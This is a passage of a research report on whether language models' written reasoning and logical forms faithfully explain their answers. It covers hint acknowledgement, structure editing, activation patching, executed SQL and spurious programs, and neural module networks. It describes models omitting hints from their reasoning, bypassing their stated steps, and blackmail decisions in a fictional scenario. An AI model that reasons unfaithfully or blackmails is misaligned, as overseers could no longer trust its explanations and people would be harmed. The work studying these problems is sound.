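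More recent rates of acknowledging hints are higher but vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, examined 10,276 answers that hints had changed in 12 open-weight models. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, but Young's hints were more explicit than the earlier ones, so the higher score may not reflect progress. A second method of classifying the same responses gave 82.6% overall. By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so people who see only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

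Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on where the hint comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models ...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on opinion questions. All 15 were less likely to say they were following a user's preference when it came through a software tool than when it was in the user's message.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can leave out a hint and still describe part of the real reasoning. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention it, and gave it to the model with the question but not the hint. In their main experiments on three small models, this reasoning alone made the answer the hint pointed to more likely.

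That is a good reason not to dismiss the rest of the reasoning, but the omission can still mislead. If a doctor writes "I think she takes 150 mg" and the model produces an argument for 150 mg, the argument may have influenced the answer, but the doctor would not learn from it that the model was repeating the doctor's guess.

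## When a model writes the structure first, does its answer follow from it?

A language model that writes a logical form before its answer may derive the answer from that form, or it may take the answer directly from the question and the note. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested how often answers follow from the structures models write first by editing those structures and checking whether the answers changed to match.

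They used four tasks in which a fixed rule, C, turns an intermediate structure into an answer:

- In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer. It marks each item on a checklist true or false, and C counts the true ones.
- In AVeriTeC, the model checks a factual claim. It answers yes-or-no questions about the evidence, and C turns these answers into a verdict of "supported" or "refuted".
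- In TabFact, the model judges whether a statement is true of a table. It writes a query, and C runs the query.
- In CRUXEval, the model predicts what a short Python function will return. It writes an execution trace, a line-by-line record of the variables' values, and C works out the return value from the trace.

Each structure implies exactly one answer under C, so if the model's answer follows from the structure, experimenters can edit the structure and know which answer the model should write.

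### Before and after an edit

In one of the study's examples, the model has to run this function on the input 3:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

The model writes a trace with y = 4 and then the answer 8. The experimenters change the trace to y = 7, put it back as if the model had written it, and have the model write only the answer again. The edited trace implies 7 × 2 = 14. If the model writes 14, its answer has followed the trace. If it still writes 8, it has probably worked out the answer from the function and the input.

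Two scores summarise the results. Let m be the model's own structure and y its answer, and let m* be the edited structure and y* the answer after the edit:

F<sub>ID</sub> = share of items with C(m) = y

F<sub>Strong</sub> = share of items with C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*

F<sub>ID</sub> (ID stands for "in-distribution") measures whether the answer is consistent with the structure the model itself wrote. F<sub>Strong</sub> also requires the answer to follow the edit, so it can't be higher than F<sub>ID</sub>. A model that answers 8 both times gets credit in F<sub>ID</sub> but not in F<sub>Strong</sub>.

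Somov and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models ranging from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. The table gives averages over all 12, followed by the scores of the largest, Qwen3-235B.

| Task | F<sub>ID</sub>, average | F<sub>Strong</sub>, average | F<sub>ID</sub>, Qwen3-235B | F<sub>Strong</sub>, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
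| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

TabFact's queries are the closest of these structures to a logical form. In its query language, the statement "The patient takes 325 mg of iron" would become roughly:

`eq{hop{filter_eq{all_rows; drug; iron}; dose}; 325 mg}`

The inner part of the logical form finds the row for iron, "hop" reads the dose from that row, and "eq" compares it with 325 mg. If an experimenter replaces "eq" with "not_eq", the verdict should change from true to false.

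Qwen3-235B lost only ten points on TabFact when the score accounted for edits. Its score of 0.66 before any edits is more worrying, because it means that the model's verdict differed from the one its own query implied for a third of the statements. Several smaller models scored below 0.3. A random verdict would match the result of a working query about half the time, so many of their queries presumably didn't run.

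On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B had the highest F<sub>ID</sub> of the 12 models but one of the lowest values of F<sub>Strong</sub>. When its original answer matched its own trace, its answer after the trace was edited matched the edited trace only about 22% of the time (0.16 / 0.74), compared with 72% for Llama-3.1 70B. Ranking the models by consistency alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that Qwen3-235B's traces best explain its answers.

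A strong coding model can often work out a short function's output without writing a trace, which may be why Qwen3-235B's answers were so little affected by the edits. Similarly, the models got 82% of AVeriTeC's verdicts right on average without writing a checklist. On RiceChem, where the grade is just the number of true items, larger models' answers followed the edits fairly well.

Models can also differ on the same problems. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more confident a model is in the right answer than in the best wrong one. On a logic task, corrupting a written step and cutting off the rest lowered this margin by 84% for Llama-3.1-8B but raised it by about half for Gemma-2-9B, which got 99% of the problems right.

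### Corrupting a right structure and correcting a wrong one

Somov and colleagues corrupted the model's structure if it was right, as in the example with y = 7, and replaced it with the correct one if it was wrong. In one example of a wrong structure, a function puts a word in capitals and adds an exclamation mark. The model's trace left "hi" in lowercase, and the model answered "hi!". Once the experimenters changed the trace to "HI", the answer should have become "HI!".

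Most models followed corrupting edits more often than correcting ones, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. The opposite would be more useful in practice, because a doctor who edits a logical form usually wants to fix a mistake. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the items that a model got wrong receive corrections. These items are probably harder, so getting from the corrected structure to the answer may be harder too.

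### Stronger instructions and training

The prompt in the main experiment didn't mention that someone might edit the models' structures. A second experiment added this warning, along with an instruction to trust the structure if it contradicted the input. A stronger version of the prompt called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and included an instruction to follow it even against common sense.

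These instructions had little consistent effect. With the strongest prompt, Qwen3-235B's F<sub>Strong</sub> rose from 0.70 to 0.86 on RiceChem but stayed at about 0.15 on CRUXEval. Qwen3-8B's F<sub>Strong</sub> rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem and fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on AVeriTeC fell to zero. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the model probably failed to write a verdict in the required format, and its low AVeriTeC score in the main experiment may have the same cause.

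The researchers also trained two models on pairs of responses, one that follows an edited structure and one that keeps the old answer, to make the models more likely to follow the edit.

| Task | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1 8B before | Llama-3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
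| CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

This training raised F<sub>Strong</sub> by much only for Qwen3-8B on RiceChem and perhaps for Llama on CRUXEval, where Llama's score varied widely between training runs. The abstract nevertheless says that the training substantially improves faithfulness under intervention. On AVeriTeC, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and its F<sub>ID</sub> from 0.72 to 0.93, but its F<sub>Strong</sub> barely changed. The model's checklists and verdicts agreed much more often, but its verdicts were about as likely as before to pass the test with edits.

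### Giving the last step to a tool

In another condition, the model wrote the structure and then called an external program that applied C to it, and the program's output counted as the answer. In most combinations of model and task, the gap between the two scores fell below 0.03. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, which had trouble copying the checklist into the call.

When the model uses a tool, the test measures only whether it copies the structure into the call. The model no longer has to apply the rule and can't write its own answer.

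Somov and colleagues conclude from the tool condition that much of the original gap arose because models had difficulty applying the rule. On this view, the model tries to work out the answer from the edited checklist or trace but makes a mistake. But for CRUXEval, they conclude that capable models actively bypass the trace and compute the answer from the function. The tool results fit both explanations, because copying avoids the difficult calculation and prevents the bypass.

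Other evidence on CRUXEval favours bypass over difficulty. Changing one value generally shouldn't make the rest of a calculation much harder; doubling 7, for example, is no harder than doubling 4. Qwen3-235B's answer matched its own trace 74% of the time, so difficulty alone can't explain the fall to 16% when the trace was edited. The larger Qwen models, which are better at code, also followed edited traces less often than some much smaller models. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation on RiceChem, where a small model may miscount.

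With the tool, average accuracy also fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval. When a program runs the query, a wrong query usually gives a wrong answer. The higher accuracy without the tool suggests that models often gave the right verdict even when their query was wrong or wouldn't run, much as the clinical network gave right answers with wrong forms. But the prompts differed between the two conditions, so some of the queries may have differed too.

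### Changing a step inside the network

Editing text shows how a model responds to different words on the page. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, also changed the internal vectors at the point where a model writes a step. They used chains of lookups among invented words, so that the model couldn't know the answers from its training. Here is a made-up example in the same style:

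> The blick of Dax is Wug. The fep of Wug is Zorp. The fep of Toma is Lirn.

The question asks for the fep of the blick of Dax. The model writes "Wug" as its first step and eventually answers "Zorp". In a second version, the blick of Dax is Toma, so the model writes "Toma" first.

The researchers record the model's internal vectors at the word "Toma" in the second version. They then run the original problem and insert those vectors where the model wrote "Wug", a technique called activation patching. The visible text still reads "Wug", but if the model's answer depends on the content of the step, it should change to "Lirn". An answer of "Lirn" is much better evidence than a change alone, because damage to the network could also change the answer but would rarely produce that word.

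Patching at the eighth of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers changed the answer to the predicted target in 76.9% of 851 cases. The table compares this result with those of the text edits and the controls.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Answers that moved to the predicted target |
|---|---|
| Patch the vectors of the written step | 76.9% |
| Patch the same vectors at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
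| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Replace the word in the written step | 88.2% |

Patching a random position shows how often the inserted vectors have the predicted effect in the wrong place. Patching the original fact shows roughly the largest effect patching can have, and patching the written step came close to it. In another control, the researchers inserted a word from an unrelated problem. Between 1% and 15% of the answers became that word, so the model usually wasn't repeating whatever they inserted.

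On the same items, text edits succeeded 11.4 points more often than patches. Only the text edit moved the answer to the target in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14. The gap was 20.2 points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 on problems with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much answers depend on written steps. They may be right, but patching is also a weaker intervention. A text edit replaces the word for every layer of the network, whereas a patch leaves the original word in place for the layers below it. Even patching the original fact worked only 83% of the time, so the method itself may account for some of the failures.

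Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, depended less on its written steps. Patches moved its answer to the target in 54.8% of cases overall, but the rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this as a weak model's written reasoning turning into narration as problems get harder. The drop could also come from errors in later lookups. After a patch at the first of six steps, the model still has to get five more lookups right, and an error in any of them counts against the patched step. The text edits scored only 9 to 19 points higher at each depth, so they must have lost much of their effect as well.

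The study includes only runs in which the model answered the original problem correctly and in the right format. This left 224 of 250 problems for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. This kind of selection can make models look more faithful. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) changed an intermediate value in arithmetic problems and gave the new versions to GLM-5.3. The model gave the answer implied by the new value 50.7% of the time over all problems, but 58.1% of the time on problems it had answered correctly in their original version.

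### Is it reasonable to ignore an edit?

Experiments that edit the trace to contradict the input face a serious objection. The function f sets y to x + 1, so for the input 3 a trace with y = 7 is wrong, and the function still returns 8. A careful person relying on the trace might notice the mistake and answer 8 anyway. A model might likewise use its trace when it looks right and go back to the function when it doesn't. If so, its failure to follow the edit doesn't prove that its original answer bypassed the trace.

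The test's format adds to the problem because the model can write only an answer after the edited structure, so it can't point out the error. Somov and colleagues therefore can't distinguish open corrections from silent ones. *RFEval* (2026), a test that inserts flawed reasoning, scores a response as faithful if the model corrects the flaw openly and as unfaithful if it does so silently.

Experiments on free-form reasoning support the objection. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. They inserted sentences into the models' reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by people or taken from another piece of reasoning had little effect on the decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects,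 in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. Awkward edits can therefore make a model seem less dependent on its reasoning than it is.

It is less clear whether models recognise the edits as edits. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, warned four strong open models that their reasoning might have been altered and asked whether it had. The models did only slightly better than guessing, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. But a model can respond to an edit without reporting it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced the word "the" with unrelated words while 19 models were writing. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned the switch, yet every model rated its next words as less likely, on average, after it. A model can also detect an arithmetic error such as 3 + 1 = 7 without identifying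 it as an edit.

Qwen3-235B can evidently answer many CRUXEval questions without following the trace. But given this objection, the fall from 0.74 to 0.16 doesn't show that it bypassed the trace in 58% of its ordinary answers.

Other results don't depend on a contradiction between the structure and the input. The mismatches between queries and verdicts on TabFact appeared before any edit. Correcting edits agree with the input, so a conflict with it can't explain why most models followed them less often than corrupting edits. The items that needed correcting may simply have been harder, in which case the gap isn't evidence that models bypass the structure, but correcting the structure still often failed to correct the answer.

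The stronger prompts also address part of the objection. When the instructions say to follow the trace even if it contradicts the function, the correct answer is 14, not 8, yet Qwen3-235B still followed few of the edited traces. A user therefore can't rely on editing the trace to control the answer, though this doesn't show how the model arrived at its original answers.

Models also don't always ignore a step because it contains a contradiction. The text edits to the lookup problems contradicted facts in the prompt, but Qwen3-4B still followed them 88% of the time. This is probably because a small model can't easily chain several lookups without writing them down, whereas Qwen3-235B can run a short function in a single pass. The models and tasks both differ, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

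### Reasoning models and gentler tests

Somov and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, in which a model writes out long working before it answers, so their results may not carry over to models that use it. The 12 models are also well behind the best systems of late 2026.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested three open models with reasoning switched on, including one of those 12, Qwen3-14B. To avoid contradictions, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and noted when it settled on its final answer. The models often settled within a single sentence, on average around the middle of the reasoning. Gemma 4 often settled after 13% to 23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Stopping at that point gave the same answer as letting the model finish.

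They also altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers in the text before it had settled on an answer, and in 95% when they made the same change to the text after that point. So the written reasoning affected these answers, but much of the later text did not. The study left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning, where it is most likely to bypass its written reasoning.

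Experimenters could test whether a model needs the logical form by making it answer just before it writes the form. If the answer is usually the same as the one it gives after writing the form, the model doesn't need the form, though it might still use it when it is there.

Another approach measures what the answer depends on without changing the text. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define bypass as a direct path from prompt to answer. They estimate it from how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the vectors of the prompt and of the reasoning. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, this measure correctly identified the model that acknowledged hints more often. A second measure, which hides the reasoning from the answer and records how much the answer shifts, ranked the two models in the wrong order. Jia and colleagues also trained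 models to discourage bypass, for example by hiding the prompt from the answer during training updates, and their measures then indicated more dependence on the reasoning.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They then removed the shared concepts to see how much the direct answer depended on them. When the overlap was high, a large effect was only 8% more likely than usual. Like agreement between two heads, overlap is weak evidence of how much the answer depends on the shared concepts.

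Outside researchers can't yet run most of these tests on the strongest closed models. Napa and colleagues point out that the interfaces to those models don't let users insert text into the reasoning, and patching requires access to the internal vectors. The companies that own the models could run the tests.

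## Does executing the logical form make it a faithful explanation?

A language model that writes a logical form and then its own answer can ignore the form. Classical semantic parsing rules this out, because the parser writes only the form and an executor computes the answer from it. Suppose a doctor asks "What is her current dose of iron?" and the hospital keeps this table:

| Row | Drug | Dose (mg) | Start date |
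|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iron | 150 | 3 May |
| 2 | Nitroglycerin | 40 | 20 May |
| 3 | Iron | 325 | 8 June |

The parser writes a database query:

`SELECT dose FROM drugs WHERE drug = 'Iron' ORDER BY start_date DESC LIMIT 1`

The database engine keeps the two iron rows, sorts them by start date with the latest first, and returns 325 from the top row. If DESC (descending) is changed to ASC (ascending), the engine puts the earliest start date first and returns 150. The rules of SQL determine what the query returns from the table, so a reader can work out the effect of this change without an experiment.

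There is a strong case for calling an executed logical form faithful, because the answer always follows from the form by a rule that anyone can look up. A doctor who doubts the answer can trace it by hand. The executed form therefore explains how the system found the answer, which the clinical network's forms could not do.

### Faithful Chain-of-Thought

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to language models. In the translation stage, a language model turns the question into a program with comments in ordinary language. In the problem-solving stage, a deterministic solver runs the program and returns the answer. If a question says that a parking lot has 3 cars and 2 more arrive, the model writes something like this:

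```
cars_at_start = 3
cars_arriving = 2
answer = cars_at_start + cars_arriving
```

Python then returns 5. For a question about a family, the program records that Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter, and the solver applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson. For a household robot, the model writes only the goal, such as getting a spilled coke into the trash, and planning software works out the actions.

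The table compares the percentage of correct answers from this method with that from ordinary step-by-step reasoning in words. Both used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code.

| Task | Dataset | Reasoning in words | Executed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GSM8K | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Working out dates | Date Understanding | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relations | CLUTRR | 48.5 | 58.9 |
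| Plans for a robot | SayCan | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| General knowledge | StrategyQA | 72.5 | 63.0 |

Executed programs did better on nine of the ten datasets in the study, so a faithful explanation doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The solver was essential in mathematics. When Codex wrote the program and then worked out the answer itself instead of using the solver, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3% to 21.5%. On TabFact, by contrast, running the query with a tool had lowered accuracy, probably because those models could often answer correctly without a good query, whereas Codex was bad at arithmetic.

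### What the solver does not check

The solver ignores the comments, so only the code is sure to be faithful. Lyu and colleagues estimate that between 1.0% and 8.9% of the outputs broke at least one of their rules for keeping the comments and code consistent. One such rule is that the code for a step may use only the earlier steps listed in its comment. The comments can still influence what code the model writes. Without them, accuracy on family relations fell from 58.9% to 9.3%, though it barely changed on GSM8K.

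The solver also accepts whatever facts the model supplies. To answer whether an apple would sink in water, the model writes that an apple has a density of 0.75 and water a density of 1, and the solver compares the two numbers. If the model had written 1.2 for the apple, the solver would have answered that it sinks. The program faithfully shows how the system compared the two densities, but not where the model got them.

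Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that the translation stage is "still opaque", so the program doesn't show why the model wrote it.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which has a language model translate logic puzzles for a solver, describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". In this report's terminology, a correct formulation affects whether the answer is right, not whether the program is faithful.

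### Right answers from wrong programs

A wrong program can also return the right answer. Suppose the parser had written this query for the doctor's question:

`SELECT MAX(dose) FROM drugs WHERE drug = 'Iron'`

This query is a spurious program. It selects the largest dose of iron instead of the current one, but it also returns 325 because the patient's latest dose happens to be the largest. If the doctor had lowered the dose to 100 mg in June, the correct query would return 100 and the spurious one would return 150.

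Spurious programs are a particular problem when developers train a parser only on questions and answers. A parser that writes the query for the largest dose gets the same reward as one that writes the query for the latest dose if both return 325. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) show how many such programs there can be. One of their questions, about a table of an athlete's results, is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" A correct form finds the first-place rows, takes the last of them and returns its venue, Thailand. Two spurious forms also return Thailand. One returns the venue of the row with the longest time, and the other takes the year in the last row, 2008, subtracts one and returns the venue for 2007.

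For each of 14,152 questions about Wikipedia tables, Pasupat and Liang searched for every logical form, up to a fixed size, that returned the right answer. They found about 25,000 such forms per question on average. Many were different ways of writing the same thing, but most were spurious. In a sample of questions for which they had written a correct form, only about 3,000 forms per question were equivalent to it.

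### Filtering with altered tables

Changing the data can separate correct forms, which should still give the right answer, from spurious ones, which will eventually give a wrong one. Pasupat and Liang filtered forms this way. For each question, they generated 30 altered tables by redrawing the cells in each column, keeping sorted columns sorted and retaining anything the question mentioned. They ran every form on all 30 tables and grouped those that gave the same answer on every table, which left an average of 1,237 groups per question.

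People then had to supply the right answers on some of the altered tables, since no program knew which group was correct. To save work, Pasupat and Liang chose the five tables that would best separate the groups. The iron table shows why the choice matters. Here are the results of three queries on the original table and on two altered versions:

| Query | Original table | Row 3 dose changed to 100 | Row 3 drug changed to aspirin |
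|---|---|---|---|
| Latest dose of iron (correct) | 325 | 100 | 150 |
| Largest dose of iron | 325 | 150 | 150 |
| Dose in the last row, whatever the drug | 325 | 100 | 325 |

Each altered table exposes one spurious query and misses the other. Pasupat and Liang measure how much uncertainty a set of tables would leave about which group is correct:

H = (1/|Q|) Σ<sub>t</sub> |F<sub>t</sub>| log |F<sub>t</sub>|

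Here |Q| is the number of groups, and |F<sub>t</sub>| is the number of groups that give the same answers, t, on the chosen tables. Logarithms are base 2, so H is in bits. The three queries start with an uncertainty of log 3, or 1.58 bits. Either altered table alone separates one query from the other two, so H = (2 log 2 + 1 log 1)/3 = 0.67 bits. Both tables together separate all three queries, so H is zero.

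Pasupat and Liang first simulated perfect annotators by computing the answers with logical forms they had written. The five tables then eliminated 98.3% of the spurious forms. For about a third of the questions, only one group remained.

Real crowd workers made the filter less reliable. On 11.3% of 177 questions, their answers eliminated every form. On a further 9%, they eliminated the correct group, so any surviving form was wrong. On the remaining questions, the filter removed 92.1% of spurious forms. Some failures came from simple mistakes and others from the altered tables, which could list a person's death before their birth. Allowing each form one disagreement with the crowd reduced the share of questions that lost every form to 3%, but the filter then removed only 78% of spurious forms.

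### Spurious queries in current systems

Researchers still usually judge systems that write SQL by running each query on one database and comparing the result with that of a human-written reference query. This test passes many queries whose results match only by chance. For example, *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes how a query that omits a condition such as "salary above 50,000" will pass if every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that.

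*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) used language models to generate a second database for each question and required the query's result to match the reference query's result on both databases. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 14 points across ten systems. On a set of 135 difficult problems, GPT 5.4's accuracy fell from 40% to between 26% and 30%, depending on which model generated the second database.

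*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to search for small databases on which two queries return different results. For example, if one query returns every ID above 1 and the other every ID above 2, the solver finds a table containing the ID 2. Under this stricter test, the reported accuracy of ten systems on a popular benchmark fell by between 11.3% and 14.2%.

The reference query was often at fault, so not all of these drops come from spurious queries. One question asked for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query contained the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, which was meant to exclude two normal results but excludes only the first. On the benchmark's database, this query returned the same date as a system's correct query. In another case, one query counted examinations and the other counted distinct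 patients. Both returned 2, and the question allowed either reading.

Some systems try to avoid spurious queries by generating several candidates. *R³-SQL* (2026) groups these by their results, then picks the query in each group that a ranker scores as the best match for the question. This should help if the ranker can distinguish "latest" from "largest", but the results can't show whether the right query was picked, since every query in a group returns the same answer.

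### Faithful to the computation, false to the question

When the engine runs the query for the largest dose and returns 325, the query is a faithful account of how the system computed the answer, even though it misrepresents what the doctor asked.

Lyu and colleagues had people check programs that had led to right answers, and some were flawed. Most were fine, including 92% of those for mathematics, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA were judged completely correct. One program correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but it relied on the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. StrategyQA's questions have only two possible answers, so a bad program will often be right by luck. The sample was small, apparently 33 programs for StrategyQA, and the judges often disagreed.

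A doctor is still better off with an executed spurious query than with an unexecuted form. The answer comes from the MAX in the query, so a doctor who reads it can notice the mistake before it harms a patient whose dose has gone down. A correct form that played no part in producing the answer would not reveal the mistake. But execution helps only if someone reads and understands the query, and people have little reason to check it when the answer is right.

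### When the steps are neural networks

SQL operations have fixed meanings, but some databases now let queries call AI models. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) evaluates systems that write such queries. For example, a query might use a language model to select patients whose notes describe a bad reaction to iron. The query shows the criterion given to the model, but not how the model determined which notes met it.

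The problem is worse if developers train the steps together. A neural module network turns a sentence into a program whose operations are small neural networks, or modules. The sentence "All the dogs are black" becomes:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The module "find" should locate every dog in the picture, "filter" should keep the black ones, and "count" should count what it receives. The sentence is true if the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs. Developers usually train the modules only on whether the final answer is right, so nothing forces each module to do what its name suggests.

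In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether each module carried out its step of the program. They used NLVR2, a set of sentences, each paired with two photographs that it describes correctly or incorrectly. They gave the network correct programs, so mistakes in translation can't explain the results. Each module assigns a probability to every box that an object detector has drawn around a possible object. They drew the correct boxes for each step of 536 examples and compared them with the modules' choices. They measured agreement with F1, where 1 is perfect, but the detector's boxes limited the best possible score to 0.89.

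| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | F1 of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Simple sum | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter, other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Restricted counter, modules trained first | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Restricted counter, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The most accurate version had by far the least faithful steps. It was almost as accurate as LXMERT, the network it builds on, which scored 71.7% without a program. A reader would see a correct program and usually a correct answer, but the modules mostly did not find the objects the program named.

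### How one module does another's work

Suppose a picture contains three dogs, two of them black, and the program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. The flexible counter receives the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it can learn to recognise black dogs itself and return 2 even if `find` and `filter` output nonsense. Because the answer is right, training does not correct them.

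The simple sum adds up the probabilities of the boxes. Because it has no access to the image, training can fix a wrong count only by correcting the probabilities that "find" and "filter" produce. But the sum counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. The restricted counter learns to ignore overlapping and unlikely boxes, with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual features.

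Even with these counters, "find" can do the filtering that "filter" is meant to do. If "find" picks out only the black dogs and "filter" passes them on unchanged, the count is still 2. The model can easily learn this because LXMERT's vector for "dogs" can also contain information about the neighbouring word "black". In one example, "find" located no llamas in a picture of llamas, presumably because it was selecting only llamas that were eating. Subramanian and colleagues therefore hid the other words from each module. They also trained "find" and "filter" in advance on pictures with labelled objects. Together, these changes raised F1 to 0.47, but accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with the flexible counter.

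The F1 score measures whether each module's output is correct, which isn't quite the same as whether the program is faithful. A module that searches for safety pins but fails to detect them also scores badly, and the best version scored 0.05 on safety pins, compared with 0.71 on dogs. But poor detection can't explain why F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.28 when only the counter changed.

Editing these programs can change the answer, because different modules then run. But unlike SQL, they have no known rule for what each step computes. If "find[dogs]" sometimes finds only the black dogs, nobody can work out from the program what an edit will do.

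### Text questions and a module that skips the program

Subramanian and colleagues found similar problems on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions that often require counting or comparing numbers. Here they measured how much probability each module gave to the right words, using a score where lower is better.

| Version of the network | F1 of answers | Error of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| No example programs, with a direct-answer module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
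| No example programs, without that module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Example programs and training for some modules' outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

The program language includes a direct-answer module, "extract-answer", that copies an answer from the passage without any of the other steps. A program that consists only of this module is faithful in the sense that it ran, but it explains nothing. The module also made the others worse, because they get no training on questions it answers. Removing it improved the other steps but lowered answer F1 by 2.7 points.

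Removing useful modules had the opposite effect. If the program for a question about the longest touchdown has no module for finding a maximum, the "find" module has to select the longest touchdown itself, although its name suggests that it finds all touchdowns.

The best remedy on DROP was to train some modules directly on the outputs they should produce, which nearly halved the error without lowering answer quality. It also helped the network with new operations. When the network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, this training raised the answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. On NLVR2, however, networks with more faithful steps didn't perform better on new kinds of program.

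### Claims of faithfulness by construction

Some later work treats execution as a guarantee of faithfulness even when neural models carry out the steps. In *Fact*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write Python programs that answer questions about images by calling vision models. They kept the programs that returned the expected answer and wrote that this "guarantees the fidelity of its reasoning process". But a program can return the expected answer by coincidence, and the vision models may arrive at it for reasons the program doesn't show. Gao and colleagues then turned the programs' traces into prose and trained other models on it. Those models answer without running a program, so even a faithful trace wouldn't make their explanations faithful.

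Lyu's thesis, *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* (2024), lists neural module networks that aren't trained on their intermediate steps among the designs that can't guarantee faithfulness. It describes some systems that run programs as faithful by construction, but adds that "we should be extra cautious about this claim".

### What execution guarantees

Execution guarantees that the answer follows from the form if the executor is fixed and the answer can't come from anywhere else. An SQL engine running on an unchanged table is fixed, apart from details such as how it orders rows with the same date. A trained module isn't fixed, because its name doesn't determine what it does.

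Parts of a system other than the logical form can also determine the answer. Lyu and colleagues also tested a version that generates 40 programs for each question and returns the most common result, which raised accuracy on family relations from 58.9% to 71.9%. Suppose 25 of the 40 programs return "grandson" and the system displays one of them. That program implies the answer, but if somebody edits it to return "nephew", the system may still answer "grandson" because the other 24 programs return it. To explain the answer fully, the system would also have to show how many programs returned each result.

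A system may also have a second way to produce an answer if the first fails. DECAF used a direct answer if none of its logical forms ran. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) adds a looser form of reasoning beside its solver, partly because language models make mistakes when they translate problems into logic. Such a system needs to show the user which method produced each answer.

Finally, a language model often rewrites the query result as a sentence. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), which tests an agent on a database of crimes in Chicago, identifies this step as a separate source of error. If the query returns 325, the model might write "She takes 325 mg three times a day", adding a frequency that isn't in the table. Showing the raw result next to the sentence would let a doctor see what the query returned.

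A system that meets these conditions reliably shows the doctor how the query produced the answer. But the model may have computed the answer first and then generated a query that returns it.

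## Can a program restate an answer the model has already worked out?

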